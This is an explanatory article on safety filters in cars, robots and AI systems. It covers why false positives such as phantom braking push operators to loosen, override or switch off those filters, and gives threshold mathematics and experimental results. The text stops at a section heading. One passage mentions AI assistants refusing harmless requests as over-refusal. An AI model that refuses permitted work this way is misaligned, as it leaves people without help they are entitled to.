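# How false positives lead operators to weaken safety filters

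## What is a safety filter, and what counts as a false positive?

A safety filter checks each action a system is about to take and blocks, replaces or flags those it classifies as dangerous. Engineers build such filters into aircraft, cars, robots, hospital software and AI systems. Automatic emergency braking, for example, monitors the road ahead and applies the brakes when a collision looks imminent. An Ohio owner of a 2021 Honda CR-V described it going wrong in a complaint to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reproduced in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11610570*. The owner was driving at about 70 mph in the middle lane of a highway when a plastic grocery bag floated in front of the car, about two feet off the ground. The car braked hard, the owner could not make it stop braking, and the traffic behind nearly hit it. The account is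 unverified, and the owner was not sure whether cruise control was on.

A safety filter that brakes a car for anything in its path will prevent some collisions, but it will also brake for bags. If it waits for overwhelming evidence, it will ignore the bags but eventually let the car hit something solid. No filter perceives the road perfectly, so its designers must accept some of each error. The people in the car experience the needless braking, perhaps repeatedly, but may never experience the collision that a looser filter would allow. This gives them an ongoing reason to ignore the filter, loosen it or switch it off. If they do, they also lose the braking when the object in the road is a person.

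### How a filter works

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, reviewed the filters that roboticists use and found that they share three parts despite very different mathematics. A monitor checks whether a proposed action is dangerous. A fallback is the safer action or less capable system that takes over when the filter intervenes. An intervention rule sets when and how the filter intervenes. Each time the filter blocks, replaces or flags an action counts as one intervention.

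Model predictive shielding, one of the simpler designs, shows how the parts work together. At each control cycle, the car's planner proposes a steering and speed command. The monitor simulates one step of that command followed by the fallback, such as full braking. If the simulated car stops without hitting anything, the real car carries out the command. Otherwise, the filter discards the command and brakes, which is still safe because the monitor checked that fallback one cycle earlier. This reasoning holds only as far as the simulation matches the road. The gap between the filter's assumptions about the world and reality is its model uncertainty.

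Hsu and colleagues also describe an ideal, the least-restrictive filter, which overrides only those actions that would immediately take the system out of the region where it can still keep itself safe. Engineers can rarely build this filter because the standard method for computing it handles at most about six continuous state variables, and a robot on a street has many more. Practical filters therefore defend a smaller region and override some actions that would have done no harm. In the extreme case, a robot avoids every collision by never moving, and Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may return it.

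How much a needless intervention disrupts a task depends heavily on the fallback, the action the robot takes when the filter intervenes. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared fallbacks for a battery-recycling robot while keeping the danger test and safety margin the same. The robot completed substantially more of its tasks when it retreated than when it held still.

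Some filters act and others only warn. The US standard for new cars, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires both: a forward collision warning, which uses a sound and a red symbol to prompt the driver, and automatic braking. A filter that only warns leaves the response to the driver. A false warning takes a moment's attention, but people who get many warnings that do not matter start responding to them less, which is called alert fatigue. A filter that acts does not need anyone's attention, but its errors are more serious and can be dangerous. NHTSA has opened an engineering analysis of Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022 after reports that emergency braking misidentified objects and stopped the truck unexpectedly. The file lists 347 incidents, 24 of them crashes or fires.

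A safety filter for software that talks to people can have the same three parts. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes a filter in which a monitor predicts where a conversation with an AI system could lead and a fallback strategy replaces outputs that put the person at risk. In an AI assistant, the fallback is often a refusal or a handover to a weaker model. Like braking for a bag, refusing a harmless request is a false positive, known as over-refusal.

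### The four outcomes

Either a hazard exists or it does not, and either the filter intervenes or it does not.

| | Filter intervenes | Filter lets the action pass |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | Correct block: the car brakes for a stopped lorry | Miss: the car hits the lorry |
| No hazard | False positive: the car brakes for a plastic bag | Correct pass: the car drives on past the bag |

A false positive is an intervention when no hazard exists. If the filter only warns, this is usually called a false alarm. A miss, or false negative, is a real hazard that the filter lets through. Both depend on whether a hazard existed, not on the filter's estimate, so a monitor that brakes for a harmless bag has produced a false positive even if it worked exactly as designed.

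Drivers can't always tell which of the outcomes in this table has occurred. Nobody notices the huge number of correct passes. Misses are rare and sometimes terrible. A correct block and a false positive can feel much the same to the driver, because once the car has braked, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

Precision is the share of interventions that were warranted. If a car brakes by itself twenty times and there was something to hit on five of those occasions, its precision is 25 percent. The base rate is the share of real hazards among the cases the filter judges, such as ten in every million objects that a braking system assesses. When hazards are that rare, even an accurate filter can produce more false positives than correct interventions. The threshold is the level of evidence of danger at which the filter intervenes. A car that brakes when it estimates a 90 percent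 chance of collision has a higher threshold than one that brakes at 50 percent.

### Wrong and merely unwelcome

People who complain about a filter do not sort their complaints into the categories in this table. A nuisance intervention is any intervention that the operator experiences as needless, and some of these are correct. For example, a driver who closes to within a car's length of a lorry at motorway speed, intending to pull out and overtake, might be irritated by a collision warning even though the danger is real.

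The survey *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls a safety filter's intervention unwanted if the user's command reflected what they meant to do. By that test, a filter that stops someone from deliberately driving a robot arm into a colleague has made an unwanted intervention. This definition is useful for measuring friction, but designers can't use it to determine whether the filter was wrong.

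*Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance on cockpit warnings from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, distinguishes false alerts from nuisance alerts by their cause. An alert is false if a failure of the alerting system or its sensor caused it. It is a nuisance if the system worked as designed but the alert was inappropriate or unnecessary for the condition. If the Honda's sensors were sound and its software misclassified the bag as an obstacle, the braking would count as a nuisance under the FAA's definitions. It is also a false positive in the terms of the table, because there was nothing dangerous in the road.

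The difference between a false alarm and a correct but unwanted one matters when someone tries to fix the filter. Better sensors can help a car recognize a bag, but they won't reduce the warnings a tailgating driver gets, because those warnings are correct. A manufacturer that silences them to please the driver gives up protection. But both kinds of alarm affect the operator in the same way. According to FAA guidance, frequent false or nuisance alerts add to a crew's workload and reduce its confidence in the system, and the crew may then ignore a real one.

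### Moving the threshold and improving discrimination

Raising a filter's threshold reduces false positives, and so does improving its discrimination, which is how well it separates hazards from harmless cases, whatever the threshold. These are different changes, but they are easy to confuse from outside.

Suppose a car's monitor scores objects for danger from 0 to 10. Six real obstacles score 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and six harmless things, such as bags and shadows, score 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the car brakes at 6 or above, it stops for four obstacles, misses two, and brakes for one harmless thing. If it brakes at 4 or above, it stops for all six obstacles but also for three harmless things. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error because the scores overlap. Between 4 and 7, raising the threshold reduces unnecessary braking but misses more obstacles, and lowering it does the reverse.

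Suppose the car has a better sensor, which recognises bags and shadows well enough to take two points off every harmless score, lowering those scores to 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the car still brakes at 4, it stops for all six obstacles, and needless stops fall from three to one. Only the better sensor reduced false positives without adding a miss.

In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan describe two separate methods for improving any yes-or-no diagnosis, in medicine or industry. One raises accuracy, and the other sets the balance so that finding the true cases does not produce an unreasonable number of false alarms. A filter needs both, because someone still has to choose a threshold however accurate the filter is. In a report on algorithms that assess people as security threats, CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, observes that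 the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) tested a filter on a simulated race car at two settings. The strict setting let the car's clearance shrink by at most 8 percent per control step, and the loose one allowed 55 percent. On the dry track that the filter assumed, the car did not crash in 60 laps at either setting, but it was a second slower per lap at the strict one (31.4 seconds against 30.4). When the researchers made the track slippery without changing the filter's assumptions, the car completed all 60 laps at the strict setting, but at the loose one it crashed in ten and timed out in two. The strict setting's extra caution had prevented no crashes on the dry track, so a team that judged it there would have loosened it.

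They also tried a filter that tightened whenever the car's sensor readings were unfamiliar to the driving software. With this filter, the car was as fast on the dry track as with the loose filter, and it finished every lap on the slippery one. The extra signal helped the system as a whole tell risky corners from routine ones. The authors call the result preliminary. It depended partly on coincidence, because the signal could not detect friction, but the unfamiliar sharp corners happened to be where low friction was most dangerous.

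Confusing a filter's threshold with its ability to tell danger from safety leads people to misread evidence. The study of the battery-recycling robot compared three danger tests that looked very different at small fixed margins. When the researchers ran each test across its whole range of margins, the trade-offs between safety and completed tasks were similar, so most of the apparent gap had come from a difference in threshold. The distinction also matters for carmakers' argument that the stricter requirements of the US braking standard would cause more needless braking, which Boigon reported in *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (2024). That follows if the systems' ability to tell danger from safety stays the same, but it is far less certain if sensors improve.

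Sometimes the public record doesn't show whether a system got better at telling real hazards from false ones or just became less likely to react. In June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into drivers' reports of "phantom braking", sudden slowing on the highway with nothing ahead. The investigation covered 695,000 Tesla cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) attributes the complaints to cruise control and driver assistance, which the agency distinguishes from emergency braking. Some of Tesla's data were consistent with a link to its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which could well have made the software worse at recognising real hazards. Tesla issued two firmware updates in early 2022 to address the problem, and reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The agency does not describe what the updates changed. Complaints would fall if the software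 recognised shadows better, but also if it were merely slower to brake.

### The forms that weakening takes

The operator is anyone who can change, override or disable the filter, whether a developer, an organisation that deploys the system, or a user. Weakening is any change that makes the filter intervene less by accepting more misses. Fewer interventions alone do not show that a filter has been weakened. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by how often each leaves the proposed command alone, and a design can improve on this measure while keeping its safety guarantee. Weakening comes in six main forms.

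- A higher threshold. The filter demands more evidence before it steps in. Usually the developer sets this, though a deploying organisation may have the setting too, and some products give users a sensitivity control.
- A delay. The filter detects the danger but waits, in case the detection turns out to be wrong. This is normally a developer's decision, and it figures in the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian.
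- Narrower scope. The filter stops checking certain actions or certain conditions. Developers write such exemptions and users often trigger them: the US braking standard allows a manufacturer to let emergency braking deactivate when the driver selects tow mode. Cockpit designers likewise inhibit alerts in phases of flight where they would be inappropriate, and the FAA asks them to show that this does not harm safety. An exemption that passes such a test weakens nothing.
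- Handing the decision to a human. A filter that used to block now asks for approval, or only warns. The developer or the deploying organisation makes the change, and the user inherits the judgement along with the stream of prompts.
- Habitual override. Nobody alters a setting, but the user learns to dismiss or overrule the filter without considering whether it might be right. Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator to cancel the phantom slowing, sensibly enough on those occasions. The FAA foresaw the habit in cockpits: its guidance says that the means of suppressing an alert caused by a system failure must not be so handy that pilots can operate it by "habitual, reflexive action".
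- Switching off. A user disables the filter, or an organisation does so for everyone. The same FAA guidance rules out pulling circuit breakers as the primary means of silencing a false alert. The US braking standard, which applies to most light vehicles built from September 2029, bars manufacturers from offering drivers a general off switch, with an exception for police vehicles. Outside low-range off-road driving, it also requires the system to return to its full default mode each time the driver starts the car.

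## Why does uncertainty about the world make a filter block too much or miss hazards?

A car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) needs about 23 metres to stop on dry asphalt, where good tyres can slow it at roughly 0.9 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity). On a wet road that allows only 0.4 g, it needs about 51 metres. These distances are the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, ignoring any delay before the brakes engage. Suppose the car's automatic emergency brake cannot measure grip, so its designer has to choose one distance at which it starts braking for an obstacle.

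| Braking starts at | Dry road (0.9 g) | Wet road (0.4 g) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 m | Stops with 28 m to spare | Stops at the obstacle |
| 35 m | Stops with 12 m to spare | Hits it at 11 m/s |
| 23 m | Stops at the obstacle | Hits it at 15 m/s |

Only the 51-metre setting prevents the collision on both roads. But on a dry road, any intervention between 51 and 23 metres comes earlier than needed. The car covers those 28 metres in 1.4 seconds. In that time, a van ahead could finish turning off, or a driver who had already seen it could brake, so the filter may stop a car that was not going to hit anything.

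The 23-metre setting avoids all of this on a dry road. On a wet road, it applies the brakes too late to stop in time, which counts as a missed hazard. A setting between the two would brake too early on a dry road and too late on a wet one. A car that could measure the grip would avoid both errors by braking at 23 metres on the dry road and at 51 on the wet one.

### Acting on the worst case

Some filters are guaranteed to keep the system safe as long as conditions stay within a stated range. To maintain that guarantee, the filter has to act as if the worst condition in the range holds.

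The designer first lists the conditions to allow for, such as any grip from 0.4 to 0.9 g. For each proposed action, the filter runs the same check as model predictive shielding, but repeats it under every condition on the list. It allows the action only if the worst result is safe, and otherwise intervenes. A single bad condition is enough to block the action, because the guarantee covers all of them and the actual condition is unknown.

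*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) sets out the standard mathematics as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent who picks the conditions. Let V(s) be the smallest safety margin the system will have from state s onwards if the fallback does its best and the opponent does its worst. If V(s) is negative, the opponent can force a failure. The filter allows an action only if V of the next state is at least zero for every condition in D, the set of conditions on the designer's list.

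Under this rule, adding a condition to D can lower the worst result but never raise it, so a longer list never unblocks an action and usually blocks more of them. The rule also contains no probabilities, so ice on the list counts as much as dry asphalt, even if the road freezes one day in a thousand.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated how uncertainty about road grip and braking changes the gap a self-driving car must keep behind the car in front. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules based on Newtonian mechanics, and assumed that both cars were travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph) and that the rear car took half a second to react. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, the safe gap is about 40 metres. If the rear car might be on ice and the front car might brake harder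 than 1 g, it is 727 metres. A car that always kept the larger gap would satisfy the rules, but few people would want to own it or drive near it.

The list also has no natural end. Koopman and colleagues describe two cars on an icy road through a steep valley. The front car slides down one side, up the other and then backwards into the car behind, which had left a large gap. They also mention a lorry shedding its load of slime eels. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a car that must never hit the one ahead, anywhere, has to assume that every car brakes as hard as the best-braking vehicle in the world. The paper proposes assuming only what is "reasonable and foreseeable". This is probably unavoidable, but the filter offers no guarantee in any condition the designer drops from the list. Koopman and colleagues warn that calling a limit the worst case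 when it is only probably the worst "simply buries the problem".

A filter can also average over the possible conditions instead of assuming the worst. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, simulated two robot arms passing a box between them when the box's weight and friction were uncertain. Their method finds the riskiest moments of the planned movement, recalculates them for many combinations of weight and friction, and weights each result by how likely that combination is. The movement goes ahead if the average risk is below a limit. A small chance that the box is very slippery therefore does not block the movement, although it would under the worst-case rule. If the box is that slippery, the arms may drop it.

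### Predicting where people will go

A car could in principle measure the road's grip, but a pedestrian's next few steps are harder to predict because she may not have decided on them yet. Filters often deal with this by calculating her reachable set, which is every position she could occupy at a given time.

In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compute the set of positions a pedestrian could reach one time step at a time. The set begins as the small area where the car's sensors place the pedestrian. For the next step, the method moves every point in that area at every velocity she might choose and adds an allowance for noise. Each later step starts from the whole enlarged area, so the uncertainty accumulates.

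Suppose the sensors locate a pedestrian to within half a metre and she might walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. After one second she could be anywhere within 2.5 metres of the measured position. An emergency brake has to look ahead for as long as the car takes to stop, which from 20 m/s is 2.3 seconds at 0.9 g, or 5.1 seconds at 0.4 g on a road with poor grip. In 2.3 seconds she could move to anywhere within about 5 metres of the measured position. In 5.1 seconds the radius is nearly 11 metres, and the area is more than four times as large. So a filter that assumes poor grip also has to predict people's positions further ahead, and may brake for someone standing well back from the kerb.

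Söderlund and colleagues describe a pedestrian on a zebra crossing with two self-driving cars approaching. Conventional methods predict such a large area where she might go that neither car can proceed. Their own method shrinks the area by using only the recorded movements of people who were behaving in the same way and heading in a similar direction. The method's guarantee then depends on classifying her behaviour correctly. If the software predicts that she will wait and she crosses, she may step outside the predicted area.

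*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) describes the full reachable set, which covers everywhere a person could move, as overly conservative, with a significant loss of robot efficiency. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) leaves out any movement that a model of human behaviour rates as less likely than a cut-off. Raising the cut-off shrinks the area the robot must avoid and reduces needless stops, but increases the chance that the person does something the filter left out.

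### Assuming the wrong grip

An experiment from October 2026 shows that assuming poor grip can fail when the filter steers as well as brakes, although the braking example suggests it is a cautious choice whose drawback is needless stops. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate how much margin a car has before it can no longer stay on a track. The network takes tyre grip as an input, so the researchers could give the filter one value and the simulated car another.

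The researchers did 30 runs for each of the 81 pairings of nine assumed and nine true grip values, which ranged from 0.52 to 1.32. A value of 0.9 allows braking at about 0.9 g. A racing controller drove the car, and the researchers had deliberately tuned it so badly that it left the track on every run without a filter. They counted an intervention whenever the filter changed the controller's command, and a violation whenever the car's centre of gravity left the track.

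The filter intervened in 92 percent of control steps at the most pessimistic assumption and in 60 percent at the most optimistic, with a steady fall in between. This is what the braking example predicts, but the violations follow a different pattern. With a true grip of 0.92, they were:

| Error in the assumed grip | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|
| None, or up to about 0.10 either way | None |
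| 0.20 too low (pessimistic) | 40% |
| 0.20 too high (optimistic) | 43% |
| 0.30 either way | About 90% |

The optimistic filter overestimated the car's safety margin, so it intervened less and let the car run off the track. The pessimistic filter intervened more than it needed to, yet failed almost as often.

Sahin and colleagues attribute the pessimistic failures to the filter issuing commands suited to a car with little grip. A steering filter uses its model both to judge whether the car is in danger and to choose the correction. Near its limit, a car with more grip than the model assumes responds more strongly to the same steering, so a correction meant to keep it on the track can presumably carry it off the other side. An emergency brake does not have this problem, because a car with more grip than assumed just stops sooner.

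On a slippery surface, overestimating grip was much worse than underestimating it. When the true grip was 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to violations in 73 percent of runs, while assuming 0.52 led to violations in 17 percent. A designer who has to guess still has reason to guess low.

Sahin and colleagues tested a filter with a modest allowance for uncertainty. It used the worst result across grip values within 10 percent of the correct one, and no car left the track. The car was somewhat slower, averaging 8.7 m/s instead of 9.5 at a grip of 0.6 on tracks the network had trained on. A filter built only for a grip of 0.92 did badly at both lower and higher grip. At 0.6, every run left the track. At 2.0, the filter intervened in 88 percent of steps, more than at any lower grip where runs finished, and 53 percent of runs still left the track.

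These intervention rates do not measure false positives directly, because the bad controller often needed correcting. With the correct grip value of 0.92, the filter intervened in about 74 percent of steps and kept every car on the track. Comparing that with the 92 percent intervention rate gives a rough idea of how many interventions were unnecessary, but the rates for a competent driver would be very different.

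The researchers also put the filter in a full-size electric car on a closed test area and told a professional driver to try to leave the marked corridor. He never succeeded, whether the filter assumed a grip of 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 or 1.00 on a surface measured at 0.92. In simulation the first failures appeared at assumed grips of 0.72 and 1.12, which the researchers did not try on the real car. They also could not confirm the trend in interventions, because two consecutive drives with the same assumption, 0.85, differed by 23 percentage points, while changing the assumption from 0.92 to 0.80 made a difference of only 4 points.

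### When a filter cannot tell safe from dangerous

Even a filter with accurate physics can be uncertain about the robot's situation. Many newer robots use a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how those numbers will change. A filter attached to the world model judges actions from the latent. If the compression discards an obstacle, a clear path and a blocked one produce nearly the same numbers, so the filter treats them alike. A filter strict enough to block the dangerous case will also block the safe one.

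In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026), Mootz, Amani and Akhavian found a way to measure how many needless refusals the latent itself causes. They take a log of past actions, each labeled safe or hazardous by its outcome, and sort it into cells of similar actions taken in situations with similar latents. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one hazardous action.

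Suppose a log contains 100 safe actions in four cells. Two cells hold 40 and 10 safe actions and no hazards. The other two hold 30 and 20 safe actions, with a couple of hazards in each. A filter that makes one decision per cell and must block every logged hazard has to refuse both mixed cells, including their 50 safe actions. The overlap, meaning the share of safe actions in cells that also contain hazards, is 50 percent, and no filter of this type can refuse fewer safe actions without missing a hazard. Mootz and colleagues prove the general case with the same count.

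They tested the measure in a simulation where a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. A block sits at a random position, visible only in the camera image. The filter checks each set of five pushes and brakes the ball if it refuses them. The researchers compared a filter on an ordinary world model, a filter on a world model also trained on the safety labels, and a filter with its own encoder, a network that compresses the images and learns from the safety labels alone. They set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2 percent of hazards.

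| Source of the filter's latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals the planner reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The filter on the ordinary world model refused nearly twice as many safe actions as the filter with its own encoder, and accepted five times as many of the hazards involving the block. Both errors occurred because it could not tell where the block was. The researchers confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter with its own encoder distinguished the two scenes in 86 percent of the pairs, while the filter on the ordinary world model did so in none.

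All three filters met or came very close to the 2 percent target overall. A team that looked only at their overall results would have thought them equally safe, although one missed about one in seven hazards involving the block. A filter can do well on average even if it cannot detect one type of hazard, because it does well on the others.

A looser threshold would have made the filters look even more alike. When the researchers let each filter accept 20 percent of hazards, all three refused only about 4 percent of safe actions. When they let each accept 0.2 percent of hazards, the filter on the ordinary world model refused 67 percent of safe actions and the one with its own encoder refused 28 percent.

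The overlap is a useful warning sign, but its exact value depends on how finely the researchers divide the cells. With twice as many latent groups, the overlap fell to about 85 percent for the ordinary world model and to 37 percent for the separate encoder. The overlap also did not predict small differences. The world model trained with safety labels had slightly less overlap than the ordinary one but refused slightly more safe actions. The filters the researchers ran could distinguish some actions within a cell, so they refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. The results come from one maze and one world model.

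### Stopping in unfamiliar conditions

A world model can also be confidently wrong about situations that never appeared in its training. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, using a model of a toy car whose training data contained no examples of the car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove there, it showed the car jumping to a safe spot elsewhere on the map. A filter relying on that prediction would have let the car enter the forbidden area.

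Their filter therefore treats unfamiliarity as a hazard. Several small networks learn to predict the world model's next latent from the same data. The networks agree where data are plentiful but tend to diverge where data are missing. If they disagree about a proposed action by more than a set limit, the filter counts the action as a failure and steers away from it.

Like any threshold, the limit trades false positives against misses. Seo and colleagues set it using recordings of familiar situations that they had kept out of training, so that the filter would rarely flag a familiar situation by mistake. By definition, they had no recordings of unfamiliar situations, so the calibration limits false positives but gives no guarantee about misses. With the calibrated limit, the toy car's filter correctly classified 93 percent of safe states and 95 percent of unsafe ones. When the researchers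 raised the limit by 0.3, it correctly classified 98 percent of safe states but only 43 percent of unsafe ones. An operator would have noticed the small drop in false positives straight away, but might not have noticed the increase in missed hazards until an accident.

How much a filter blocks also depends on which type of uncertainty it reacts to. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Without a filter, it failed 41 percent of the time. A filter that reacted only to gaps in the model's knowledge cut failures to 20 percent, but the robot ran out of time in another 8 percent of attempts. A version that also reacted to ordinary randomness in the scene cut failures only slightly further, to 18 percent, and the robot ran out of time in 28 percent of attempts.

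An uncertain filter also has to check whether its fallback is reliable. Under a rule that Seo and colleagues added, the robot carries out the proposed action if it looks safe. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback, provided the networks' predictions of what the fallback will do are similar enough. If those predictions differ too much, the robot halts and waits for a person.

The rule was demonstrated on a real robot arm playing Jenga under a person's remote control. When the target block was a different colour, the networks' outputs still agreed and the filter worked normally. When the scene changed much more, the disagreement passed the limit and the robot halted. The demonstration covered only a handful of scenes, too few to show how often the robot would halt needlessly in regular use. Halting is a reasonable last resort for an arm beside a wooden tower, but a car at 20 m/s needs 23 to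 51 metres of clear road to stop.

### From the laboratory to the road

Researchers can measure exactly how wrong the filter is in a simulation because they know the true grip. On the road nobody knows the true grip, and it can change within a few metres. Koopman and colleagues describe a car braking on a cleared strip of a snowy road while the car behind, slightly to the side, is on ice. Worn brakes and tyres alter the grip too. Sahin and colleagues tested their real car only on dry pavement, and Seo and colleagues kept their Jenga tower in one arrangement.

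The researchers also chose how often hazards occurred. The racing controller left the track on every unfiltered run, and random pushes in the maze were hazardous 17 percent of the time. To compare their filter with an older one on the real arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had fallen. It fell in 8 percent of replays with their filter and 82 percent with the older one. This is strong evidence that the new filter catches hazards, but the test did not measure how often the filter would interrupt a game that was going well, because every recording ended in failure.

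The experiments also didn't require anyone to use the filter long term. The professional driver's task was to fight it for one test session, and the driver could not respond to its interruptions by turning it off permanently.

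## How strict should a filter be when real hazards are rare?

Nearly everything a filter checks on an ordinary road is harmless, whereas 17 percent of the random pushes in the maze were hazardous. The rarer hazards are, the more evidence a filter should need before it intervenes. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, specifies how much evidence that is.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

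The likelihood ratio, L, of a filter's evidence is how many times more often that evidence appears when there is a hazard than when there is none. If a radar echo of a certain shape appears in 30 percent of cases with a person in the road and in 2 percent of cases without one, L is 15.

Let p be the base rate, F the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a miss. Before the echo arrives, the odds of a hazard are p to (1 − p). By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies those odds by L:

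odds of a hazard = L × p/(1 − p)

Intervening costs F if the case turns out to be harmless, and letting the action pass costs M if it turns out to be a hazard. Intervening is therefore cheaper on average when the chance of a hazard times M is greater than the chance of no hazard times F, which is the same as saying that the odds of a hazard exceed F/M. Putting in the odds from above and moving the base rate to the other side gives the rule:

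intervene when L > ((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)

The threshold rises as hazards get rarer and falls as misses get worse. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, uses a more general version with a separate value for each of the four outcomes. There, M is the difference in value between missing a hazard and catching it. This matters for a brake because even a justified emergency stop can hurt someone.

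Two simple rules for setting a filter's strictness do badly when hazards are rare. One is to maximize the number of correct decisions, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. With one hazard in 100,000 cases, a filter that never intervened would be right 99.999 percent of the time, so a filter following this rule would almost never intervene. The other is to ignore the base rate and assume that a hazard is as likely as a harmless case. If a miss is 20,000 times as harmful as a false positive, a filter following this rule would intervene on almost anything.

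It is also risky to reuse a laboratory threshold where hazards have a different base rate. In the maze, the odds against a hazard, (1 − p)/p, were about 5 to 1. With one hazard per 100,000 cases, they are about 100,000 to 1, so the filter should require about 20,000 times as much evidence if each kind of error does as much harm as it did in the maze.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) examined how the base rate of hazards affects collision warnings and concluded that only a small proportion of the warnings would be warranted. In a review of how people use automation, published the same year, Parasuraman and Riley blamed false alarms for much of the neglect of automation. They found that false alarms were often frequent because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base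 rate.

Smith and Zhang (2004), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, a review for a US government programme, describe the first results from a field test in which a forward collision warning sounded about four times per 100 miles. The drivers tended to call the system unreliable. The review also cites an estimate that a vehicle has a 9 percent chance of running into the back of another, in a crash that the police record, over a working life of about 11.5 years. At an assumed 12,000 miles a year, the car would give about 5,500 warnings over its life, or about 61,000 for each such crash, even if it warned of every one. The share of useful warnings is higher than this suggests, because near-crashes deserve warnings too, but Smith and Zhang still expected needless alerts to outnumber appropriate ones by several orders of magnitude.

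### An example with two filters

In this invented example, one case in every 100,000 is a hazard, and a miss is 20,000 times as bad as a false positive. Filter A catches 99 percent of hazards and intervenes in 1 percent of harmless cases. Filter B, which is looser, catches 90 percent of hazards and intervenes in 0.1 percent of harmless cases.

| Per 100,000 cases | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
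| Hazards caught, on average | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| False positives | 1,000 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Harm prevented | 19,800 | 18,000 |
| Harm prevented minus cost of false positives | 18,800 | 17,900 |

More than 99 percent of both filters' interventions are false positives, yet both filters are well worth having. A is better for society as a whole because it causes 900 more false positives than B, but the extra hazards it catches are worth 1,800 false positives.

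Under the rule, society's threshold is 99,999 × (1/20,000), or about 5, so the radar echo with a likelihood ratio of 15 is enough to justify braking. After that echo, the chance of a hazard is only about 1 in 6,700. But a 1 in 6,700 chance of losing 20,000 is an expected loss of about 3, compared with a loss of 1 from a needless stop. An operator who gets thousands of needless stops for each useful one may reasonably doubt that anyone did this calculation.

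### When the operator bears only some of the harm

The table adds up costs and benefits regardless of who receives them. The operator bears the burden of every false positive, as the driver does when the car brakes for a bag. The harm from a miss may fall mainly on someone else, such as a pedestrian or an insurer. Suppose the operator bears only 4 percent of that harm, or 800 out of 20,000.

For this operator, filter A prevents 792 in harm but its false positives cost 1,000, so the operator switches it off. Filter B prevents 720 in harm and its false positives cost 100, so the operator keeps it. In both cases, the operator has correctly weighed the costs that fall on them.

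Replacing 20,000 with 800 in the rule gives the operator a threshold of 125, compared with 5 for society. The operator's threshold is 25 times society's because the operator bears 4 percent of the harm, and 1 divided by 0.04 is 25. This ratio doesn't depend on the base rate. An operator who bore 10 percent of the harm would want a threshold ten times society's.

A filter is worth keeping if the share of hazards it catches, divided by the share of harmless cases it blocks, is greater than the same threshold. That ratio is 99 for A and 900 for B. Both exceed society's threshold of 5, but only B exceeds the operator's threshold of 125, so the operator will keep only B.

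If every operator would switch A off, A would prevent nothing and B would prevent 17,900. B can still be the better choice even if most operators would tolerate A. With every operator using it, A prevents 18,800, which is only 900 more than B. That advantage disappears once about one operator in twenty switches A off, provided that every operator keeps B on.

The people who set thresholds can have the opposite incentive. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" to alarms, in which thresholds are usually very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. This makes sense for a manufacturer that expects lawsuits over missed hazards and loses little when false positives irritate its customers. If the manufacturer bore all the harm of a miss and 4 percent of the harm of a false positive, its preferred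 threshold would be 0.2, while the operator's would be 125 and the best one for society would be 5. At 0.2, the filter would sometimes intervene on evidence that made a hazard less likely.

People who raise a false alarm can also be blamed for it. Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (2024) found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large risks because they expected to be blamed if nothing happened. Developers who expect to be mocked for an overcautious product could be similarly reluctant, and would then choose a threshold closer to the operator's.

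### Models in which people can ignore the warning

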